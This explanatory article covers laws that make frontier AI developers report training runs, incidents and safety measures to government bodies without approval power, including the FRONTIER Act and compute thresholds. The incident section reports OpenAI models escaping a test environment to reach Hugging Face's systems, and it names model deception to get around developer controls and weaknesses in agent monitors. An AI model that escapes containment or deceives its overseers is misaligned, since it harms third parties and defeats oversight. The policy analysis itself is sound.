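# Mandatory reporting by AI developers to legislatures that have no power to approve or block

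## What a duty to report without approval is

Mandatory reporting legally requires the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to tell a public body what they are building, how they test it and what has gone wrong. A company that meets this reporting duty by filing an honest report on time can carry on, because the body that reads the report has no approval power, which is the legal authority to require permission for an activity and to refuse that permission. A legislature that receives the reports could still ban a model, but only by passing a new law.

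Researchers and policy writers proposed the idea in 2023 and 2024. By mid-2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws with reporting duties, and bills in the US Congress would create national ones. People often mistake such a duty for a company's promise to publish, which is weaker, or for a licence, which is stronger, partly because the bills tend to combine several arrangements in a single text.

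### The basic terms

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company trains the model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. A training run is one round of this process, from the start of computation to a finished set of weights.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds), would perform roughly 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Several US laws and bills set their threshold at 10^26, so this run would fall just above it. Lawmakers like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute is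 only loosely related to a model's ability. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a Stanford group, warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay on the feasibility of AI rules, that better algorithms can give small models abilities that once required much larger ones.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a threshold of capability or computing power. Each law sets its own threshold, and many add a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A reporting duty that applies to the company can cover work that never becomes a product, including some internal deployment. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. A safety framework is the developer's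 written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models.

Reports from developers come in two forms. A periodic report is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and an incident report is due within a set time after a specified failure, breach or dangerous discovery.

Outsiders can see very little of this. Someone using a released chatbot sees only their questions and its answers. They can't count the chips behind it, or learn which safety tests the company ran and which ones the model failed. Nor can they tell whether a more capable model is already writing code for the company's engineers, or whether someone has stolen a copy of the weights. Testing the product gives limited information because, as Guha and colleagues point out, a model's abilities can grow after release through further training, better prompting or a connection to other software.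 Even outsiders whom the companies let in face limits. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, must justify in advance every piece of information they want to make public.

### One training run under different rules

A hypothetical company, Northmere, plans the ninety-day run worked out above. It will start the run on 1 March, give the finished model to its own engineers in June, and sell access to the public in September.

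Under voluntary disclosure, Northmere chooses what to publish. It might publish its safety framework and a summary of its tests, then stop next year. Nobody outside the company can stop the run or require Northmere to disclose it. Government schemes can also be voluntary. In June 2026 the White House set up a scheme through which companies may give the federal government access to models before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, stresses that participation is optional.

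A reporting duty requires Northmere to disclose information about a training run but leaves the company free to decide whether to train. Depending on the law, it might have to describe the run, file its test results, and give notice within days if someone steals the weights. The government can fine it for lying or missing the deadline. But the duty itself gives officials no power to stop the training, even if a truthful report alarms them.

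A reporting duty can also require a waiting period after notice. If Northmere filed its plans on 30 January, for example, it could not begin until thirty days had passed. American merger law works in roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for a month, while officials decide whether to challenge the deal. If nobody acts in that time, the merger can go ahead. A rule that requires a report before release creates a waiting period only if it also fixes a minimum interval between the two. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), for instance, proposes that developers report qualifying models to a government database before public deployment. Without a minimum interval, Northmere could satisfy such a rule by filing and releasing on the same day.

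Where the government can issue emergency orders, Northmere trains without asking anyone, but the government may step in later if it finds imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, contains such a power alongside its reporting duties. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill's text, in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, ties catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, and it counts only certain kinds of incident, such as help with a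 biological weapon.

Someone other than the developer can supply the information that triggers an order. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to retain an independent verifier, an outside organisation that checks a developer's claims. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier would have 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary after judging the danger imminent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a narrower power. Under that bill, only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under both texts, a member of Congress who learned of the danger would have to persuade someone else to use the power.

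Under licensing, by contrast, Northmere may not operate, or may not train or release this model, without a permit that the government can refuse or withdraw. A January 2024 Lawfare article gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves a new aeroplane before anyone flies it. A bill can also place a condition on just one stage. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That condition would affect Northmere's sales in September more than its start in March.

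A quick way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the government does nothing. Under a reporting duty or an emergency power, Northmere trains on schedule. Under a waiting period, it also trains on schedule if it filed its plans thirty days ahead. If training runs require a licence, Northmere never starts, and it has to produce the evidence needed to get one.

### Why legislators would want the reports

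The case for reporting is that legislators have to decide whether and how to regulate frontier AI while knowing far less about the technology than the companies do. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call this an information deficit between industry and government. As an example of its effects, they note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems that underlie products like ChatGPT.

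Ignorance can lead a legislature to do too much or too little. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that an uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. Their agreement is more telling because they had disagreed about California's most ambitious AI bill and still did. Guha and colleagues recall that a 2010 breakthrough in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and fears of home-made pathogens, and that the feared disasters did not happen. This makes them wary of heavy AI regulation, but they also recommend measures to narrow the information gap, including the reporting of harmful events.

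Thomas Woodside, writing in 2024 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also described reporting as a hedge. If the most serious risks never appear, companies have lost little by sending in results of tests they were probably running anyway. If the risks do appear, the government has an early warning. Anthropic, an AI developer, makes a version of this argument in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, which presents disclosure as a source of evidence on whether further regulation is warranted. Anthropic has an interest in rules milder than licensing, so its support is weak evidence that reporting would be enough.

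Another argument for reporting is about democracy, and it would hold even if reports never improved a law. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argue that it is not democratically legitimate for companies alone to have this insight into a technology with such large consequences. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was advising OpenAI at the time, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

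None of this shows that reporting is enough. Woodside himself added that early warning helps little if nobody can respond to it, and suggested that Congress consider a separate, perhaps temporary, power to halt a dangerous system. The knowledge gap is a good reason to collect information, but people who agree about the gap disagree widely about what the government should be able to do with that information.

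### Legislature or agency

A law can require a developer such as Northmere to file its report directly with the legislature, where a committee and its staff would read the company's own words. It can instead require the developer to file with an agency, which then informs the legislature through a notice, a summary or an annual report. Most AI proposals take this second approach. An oversight body is an agency, office or committee that receives reports on behalf of a legislature or the public.

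The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, is an example of reporting through an agency. Developers would report to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering dangerous activity, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Only in the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, would Commerce have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees. If the 48 hours start when Commerce receives the report, Congress could learn of the danger nine days after the company did. California's SB 53 likewise has developers send incident reports to an agency, the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute's text on CounselStack.

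There are practical reasons for sending reports through an intermediary. Kolt and colleagues list what a government recipient needs: enough security to protect sensitive files, staff who can understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. A legislature has plenty of legal authority, but it is much less clear that a committee has a secure archive and a team of machine-learning specialists. Kolt and colleagues name federal agencies and White House offices as suitable American recipients, but no committee of Congress. Legislators then depend on the intermediary, however, and it may belong to an administration with its own reasons for publicising or playing down what it has learned.

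### From a licensing agency to reporting laws

The public debate in Washington began with licensing, one of the stronger options. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged senators at a hearing to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Guha and colleagues list both him and Microsoft among those calling for licences. Later that year Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body and take part in incident reporting.

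Hadfield and colleagues had proposed a more modest registry in July 2023. Developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4's level, then OpenAI's best system, would confidentially tell a government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the weights. The registry might sit in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and registration need not bring other substantive requirements at first.

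Their plan nonetheless went further than a plain reporting duty. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, and a developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration. Guha and colleagues observe that regulators do not cleanly separate registration from licensing, and this proposal shows why. A company keeps control of its plans if the registry must accept every complete and truthful filing, but if officials can reject a filing because they dislike the model, the registry is in effect a licensing office.

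In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report certain large training runs to the federal government. A few months later Woodside pointed out that a future president could rescind the order, and he urged Congress to put the duty into a statute. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which went well beyond reporting and would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

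About two weeks after the veto, Ball and Kokotajlo published their case for putting transparency first. They wanted companies to disclose major new capabilities when they first observe them, to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and to publish safety cases, which are structured explanations of why a model will not cause a catastrophe. Regulators would not have to approve the safety cases. The proposal also included legal protection for whistleblowers. The disclosures were meant mainly for the public and the scientific community, not a legislature. Ball and Kokotajlo left open whether the measures should be law or voluntary commitments.

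State legislators took up much of this programme. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) that December. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026, which requires developers to use outside evaluators, a requirement the other two states had dropped. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. That helps explain how the laws passed, but it also means they may require little that the companies were not already doing.

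Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that would have placed duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The sponsors then split it into separate bills, and the frontier safety provisions went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. She might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

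## Who must report, and how often

A reporting law first has to define the companies it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used four tests: the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, its spending on AI, and the model's abilities. Each test misclassifies some companies, so recent bills tend to combine them.

### Counting compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

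compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are, for practical purposes, the model's weights. Tokens are the fragments of text it trains on, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to correct the weights. That gives the six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would therefore need

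6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just above a 10^26 threshold.

When a run is this close to the threshold, the way operations are counted can decide which side it falls on. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If the pair counted as one, the same run would come to 0.6 × 10^26 operations and fall below the threshold.

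Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works, causes a bigger problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens. That takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations, so the model is below the threshold. The company then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards the model for good answers. The total is now 1.04 × 10^26. Whether the company has to report depends on whether the law adds the two stages together.

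The 2024 proposal was ambiguous about this. Its definition of training included fine-tuning, but the duty applied to any single training run above 10^26, so the company could argue that it had done two runs and that neither was large enough. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. This seems the safer rule, because otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by moving work from the original run to later stages. But the bill does not plainly say whether a company that makes small changes to a large model someone else trained must count the original run, which might exceed the threshold on its own.

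A compute threshold also misses small, specialised models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 dealt with one group of them by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but only Congress could lower them. Raising them makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed them. But the bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which can make smaller models more dangerous and are therefore a reason to lower the thresholds.

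### Revenue, spending and capability

A revenue test spares universities and start-ups that could not easily afford a compliance department. But under a test like the $500 million threshold in the June 2026 discussion draft, a company with rich investors and nothing to sell could train a very capable model, use it only internally, and remain exempt for years.

The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, is a frontier developer whatever its revenue. Two higher tiers carry more duties. A large frontier developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both calculations include affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid the higher tiers by splitting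 up a business.

A company has to meet both the revenue figure and the spending figure. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion on AI and earned $30 million would stay in the bottom tier, however capable its models. The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, among other things, but its list does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers. Many companies use the same chips for training and for serving customers, so accountants would have to work out how much of the chips' cost counts.

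A capability test would target what legislators worry about. Executive Order 14110 defined the models it covered partly by whether they perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make weapons. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the order used compute thresholds as a substitute until the Commerce Department could define something better.

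The current administration has tried a capability test in its voluntary scheme for access to models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which created the scheme, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to determine whether a system's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". In principle this would catch a small model unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss, but not a model dangerous only in biology. A company may also struggle to predict the result of a secret test. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part.

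A more basic difficulty is that nobody has agreed how to measure many of the relevant abilities. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that this is a problem even for cyber and biological capability. It is a bigger problem for a model's capacity to escape control or improve itself. OpenAI's proposal would have the government develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it will measure. Khan adds that until someone writes down the threshold and decides who pays for compliance, nobody can know whether a law will spare start-ups or make it more expensive for them to enter the field.

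For now, compute makes sense as the first trigger for a reporting duty, with capability tests to bring in models that slip underneath.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

The federal government briefly required AI developers to report to it. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

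The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a cluster of linked chips capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. A company could meet one threshold without meeting the other. Northmere's 50,000 chips can perform at most 5 × 10^19 operations a second in total, half the cluster threshold, but ninety days of training takes its model past 10^26 operations, so it would have had to report the model but not the chips.

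Congress had passed no law requiring any of this, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president collect information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce argued in its 2024 proposal that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or misuse them.

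Critics thought this stretched the Act too far. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for concrete supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority for some of the order's provisions. But the Act expressly allows industry studies, so a demand for information was easier to defend than a power to restrict models would have been. A statute written for AI would avoid this dispute over presidential authority.

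The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed replacing this single survey with quarterly reporting. Companies would have to report if they carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months. The proposal left biological models to a separate survey.

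Under the proposed cycle, a company would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October to list its covered activities for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

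How much warning the government would get of Northmere's run, which starts on 1 March, depends on when the company decided on it. If Northmere was already planning the run the previous autumn, it would have to include it in the notice due on 15 October, four and a half months before the start. If it decided in late January, just after a deadline, its first notice would be due on 15 April, halfway through the ninety-day run.

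The expected burden was small. The bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's time every quarter. The bureau had an interest in a low estimate and had not yet run a quarterly cycle. But even if the true figure were five times higher, the burden would be very small for companies that can afford such training runs.

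President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. Woodside had warned that a successor might do this. The federal effort lasted less than fifteen months and produced a survey, whose answers went to Commerce, not Congress. It offers little evidence about how regular reporting would work.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would put a reporting duty into federal law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The House referred the bill to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined AI package.

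The table lists the bill's main reports. Each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it, and very large developers would also have to hire outside verifiers.

| Report | Who owes it | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry statement | Large and very large developers | Before developing or operating a frontier model; renewed at least yearly | Under Secretary of Commerce |
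| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large and very large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Under Secretary, confidentially |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary, confidentially |
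| Urgent incident report | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law enforcement |

The registry would collect much less information than the one Hadfield and colleagues proposed. A company would give its name, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but would not have to describe its models. A large developer may not train or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. This resembles licensing, except that the registry provision states no ground on which the Under Secretary could reject a complete and truthful statement.

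None of these reports would give the government advance notice of a particular training run. If Northmere were a large developer, it would start its run in March having filed only its corporate details. The first quarterly summary to mention the model might come in the summer, after Northmere's engineers had begun using it, and the transparency report would follow in September.

If Northmere were in the bottom tier, the government might learn even less. Northmere would owe no quarterly summary, and it would owe no transparency report if it kept the model to itself, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders. A company that spent $900 million, crossed the compute threshold and never released a product would have to report incidents and nothing else in the table. This is a serious omission because a laboratory that wanted to automate its own research might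 do the same.

Trahan's planned revision would address part of the problem by setting disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. It would also require audits of such work and override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. The July version would restrict states more, barring them from imposing new obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, external auditing or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

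Another House bill seeks similar information but would let developers withhold it, even if it were alarming. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in August 2026, would let federal evaluators request a developer's internal figures on AI-assisted development, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed. Harrigan's office stressed that participation would stay voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

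### Choosing an interval

When a company misses a periodic report, such as a quarterly filing, the recipient can easily notice and ask why. The absence of an incident report is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong, that the company didn't notice, or that it decided the event did not count. But incident reports can arrive within days, when there may still be time to respond.

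Only a report filed before a training run reaches the government while the company can still easily change its plans. The government could use it to count large runs and to check security before there are any weights to steal. But the report can contain little information about danger, because the company doesn't yet know exactly what the model will be able to do.

The right interval for periodic reports depends on how quickly the facts change. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled human would take. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says this length has been doubling roughly every four months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter version that requires success 80 percent of the time.

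If the length of the tasks that the best models can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in *m* months. That is about 1.7-fold between quarterly reports and 8-fold between annual ones. Suppose a legislator read in an annual report in January that the best models could do one-hour tasks. By the following January, the best models could do a full day's work, but the legislator would still be relying on the old report.

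In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can handle had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace it doubles in a quarter and grows about 17-fold in a year. At the slower historical rate of a doubling every seven months, it still more than triples in a year. METR regards its readings above 16 hours as unreliable, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Still, annual reports alone look too slow at any of these rates, and quarterly ones look tolerable.

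By the same arithmetic, the FRONTIER Act's schedule for reviewing its thresholds looks much worse. If the Under Secretary waits the full two years between reviews, the task length doubles six times, a 64-fold increase.

More frequent reports take more work to write and read, and a monthly filing could easily become a form that nobody studies. Keeping a quarterly schedule and adding reports after events such as a release or the discovery of a dangerous ability may be better. This would also deal with the late decision in the Northmere example, because a rule requiring notice thirty days before any covered run starts would work whatever the date.

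### What counts as an incident

Reports triggered by events need a definition of the event, which drafters have struggled with most. The US House of Representatives text lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

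Every item on this list raises questions. Unauthorised access has no minimum severity, so it could include a contractor who briefly had the wrong permissions. It probably excludes an attempted theft that the company's defences stopped, even though regulators would want to know about it. Harm from a catastrophic risk is much clearer, but by that point more than 50 people may be dead or injured. The bill's definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means. Deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception.

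In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their restricted environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. The exception for tests would probably not excuse OpenAI from reporting, because it covers only deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. But unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, the duty to report would depend on the phrase "loss of control", which the law does not define. Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of the models, but a company's lawyers might argue that it regained control by shutting them down.

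The due date also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The 72 hours run from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a report would have been due around 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. If the clock started with the attack, companies could be required to report things they don't yet know. But starting it at discovery gives them a reason to look less closely. The AI Incident Reporting Act's seven-day limit has the same weakness because it also runs from discovery.

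Leaving such definitions until later can delay a reporting law, as has happened in cybersecurity. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Congress left CISA to define by rule who was covered and what they had to report. CISA published a proposal in April 2024. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, citing the volume of comments and a wish to simplify the requirements, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

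CISA missed the September target too. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), it sent the rule for final White House review on 1 October 2026. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after the law passed. Until then the reporting duty doesn't bind anyone. Even the finished rule will leave much to judgement, because an incident must be "substantial" to be reportable, and that depends on facts such as how seriously it disrupts operations or affects safety.

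Khan sees the same danger in the phrase "critical safety incident", which OpenAI's proposal also uses. The comparison is fair, but CIRCIA had problems an AI law would not. CISA estimated that its rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, whereas Commerce expected at most 15 AI developers. With so few companies, an official who was unsure whether an event should count could telephone the company. A lapse in funding for the Department of Homeland Security also delayed CISA's public meetings from the spring of 2026 until June.

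The FRONTIER Act avoids much of the delay by defining an incident in the statute, so companies would not have to wait for a rule. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a confidential channel for reports and could ask for further details by regulation. But a poor definition would be hard to change, and the bill as drafted gives the Under Secretary no express power to add new kinds of incident. Congress could reduce that risk by listing a few clear events in the law, such as the theft of weights or a model's unauthorised entry into another company's systems, and letting the Under Secretary add to the list.

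## What a report says about training runs and safety measures

Laws are often clearer about when a report is due than about what it must contain. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that the law does not specify what companies should disclose about that use. Kolt and colleagues noticed a similar gap in Executive Order 14110, which required "information, reports, or records" about training but left the details for later.

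The public reports have a longer list of contents. Under the June 2026 discussion draft, a developer would publish a model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as its risk assessments and the steps it took to reduce risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Some of this is not much help to legislators, since the supported languages, for example, are unlikely to affect a vote. A better list would be based on the decisions legislators face and what they would need to know to make them.

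### The training run

A report should give the compute used for each training run in the reporting period and the compute planned for each upcoming run, with fine-tuning listed separately. Legislators need these figures to decide whether the law's threshold is at the right level and how many staff the oversight body needs. If six developers each report one run above 10^26 operations this year and plan four each for next year, an agency with enough staff for six runs will soon face 24. Companies change their plans, so the figure for next year is only an estimate, but budgets always rely on such estimates.

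The useful dates in a report are the start of the training run, its expected end, the model's first internal use and its release. A committee can use them to work out how long it has to hold a hearing, or to ask an agency to test the model, before the public gets access. Dates from several reports also show whether companies are using models internally for longer before releasing them. Northmere's gap between internal use and release is three months. If that grew to nine, rules that apply at release would take effect nine months after the company started using the model, instead of three, and legislators would have a reason to make them apply earlier.

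**Location and security of the hardware.** Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers list their processors and networking equipment, their cloud providers, the locations of the data centres, and any known security flaws in the products they use, with their reasons for using those products anyway. This would help a legislature decide whether to set minimum security standards. The locations also matter for emergency powers, because an American order to halt a run is much harder to enforce against a data centre abroad. A committee probably needs only the country, the operator and the security standard, not street addresses.

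The report should state which organisations have copies of the model's weights and roughly how many people can access them. If a cloud provider and two business partners also store Northmere's weights, a security rule that binds only developers will miss three of the four places they could be stolen from. Legislators also need to know whether the company plans to publish the weights, because no order can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

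**How much of the work AI systems did.** Companies already publish some of this information. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average productivity gain for staff using its Mythos Preview model. Neither disclosure shows whether anyone checked the AI's work. To judge that, a legislator would want to know what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviewed, and how long the models typically ran without human direction. If the reviewed share fell from 90 percent to 40 percent in a year, that would be a case for requiring human review of the most sensitive changes.

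### Safety measures

**Dangerous-capability tests** measure whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report how much more a model helps than existing methods that don't use AI. That comparison helps legislators decide where to act. If a model gives a novice much more help than a search engine does, it might make sense to tighten controls on the sale of synthetic DNA, which would work whichever model the novice used. But the results mean little unless the report also describes the test conditions. A company will get a reassuringly low score if it tests a model that still refuses dangerous requests, or if it puts little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

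A list of safeguards is not very informative without their known failures, because most safeguards fail if attacked hard enough. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Legislators who regularly read results like this might decide to require outside testing. They would need to know how long the attack took and whether the company had fixed the vulnerabilities, but not the technical details, which could help an attacker.

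**Departures from the safety framework.** If companies regularly break their own rules, a legislature might turn some of those rules into law. Kolt and colleagues would have developers report internal procedures that failed or that they did not adopt. But a company can avoid a departure by changing its framework first. Suppose Northmere had promised outside testing before internal use, and deleted the promise at the end of May. In June it could give its engineers a model that no outsider had tested and still follow its framework. The June 2026 draft would give companies 30 days to publish a material change, so the public might find out only after the engineers had started using the model. A report should therefore list changes to the framework as well as departures from it.

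**Internal deployment.** Legislators need to know what a model does inside the company to decide whether safety rules should apply before release. This item is so broad that Charnock and colleagues devote their whole paper to it. Their proposal is discussed below.

**Incidents and near misses.** A near miss is a harm that almost happened, such as a foiled theft of model weights. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident probably excludes such a theft. Near misses are rarely urgent, so they fit well in a periodic report, and a legislature that saw ten attempted thefts in one quarter might widen the legal definition of an incident. But the count can also rise because a company has started looking harder, so the report should also state how much of its models' activity the company monitors.

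**Staff and compute spent on safety.** These figures would help legislators decide whether companies' safety research is keeping up or whether the government should pay for more. This is probably the weakest item on the list because nobody agrees on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Companies can also choose a flattering measure. If Northmere's total compute triples while the share it spends on safety falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, its safety compute has still grown by half. The report should give both the growth and the share, so that legislators don't have to rely on whichever figure Northmere or its critics choose to quote.

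### Which recipients see what

Kolt and colleagues sort what developers report into three categories and decide who sees each one.

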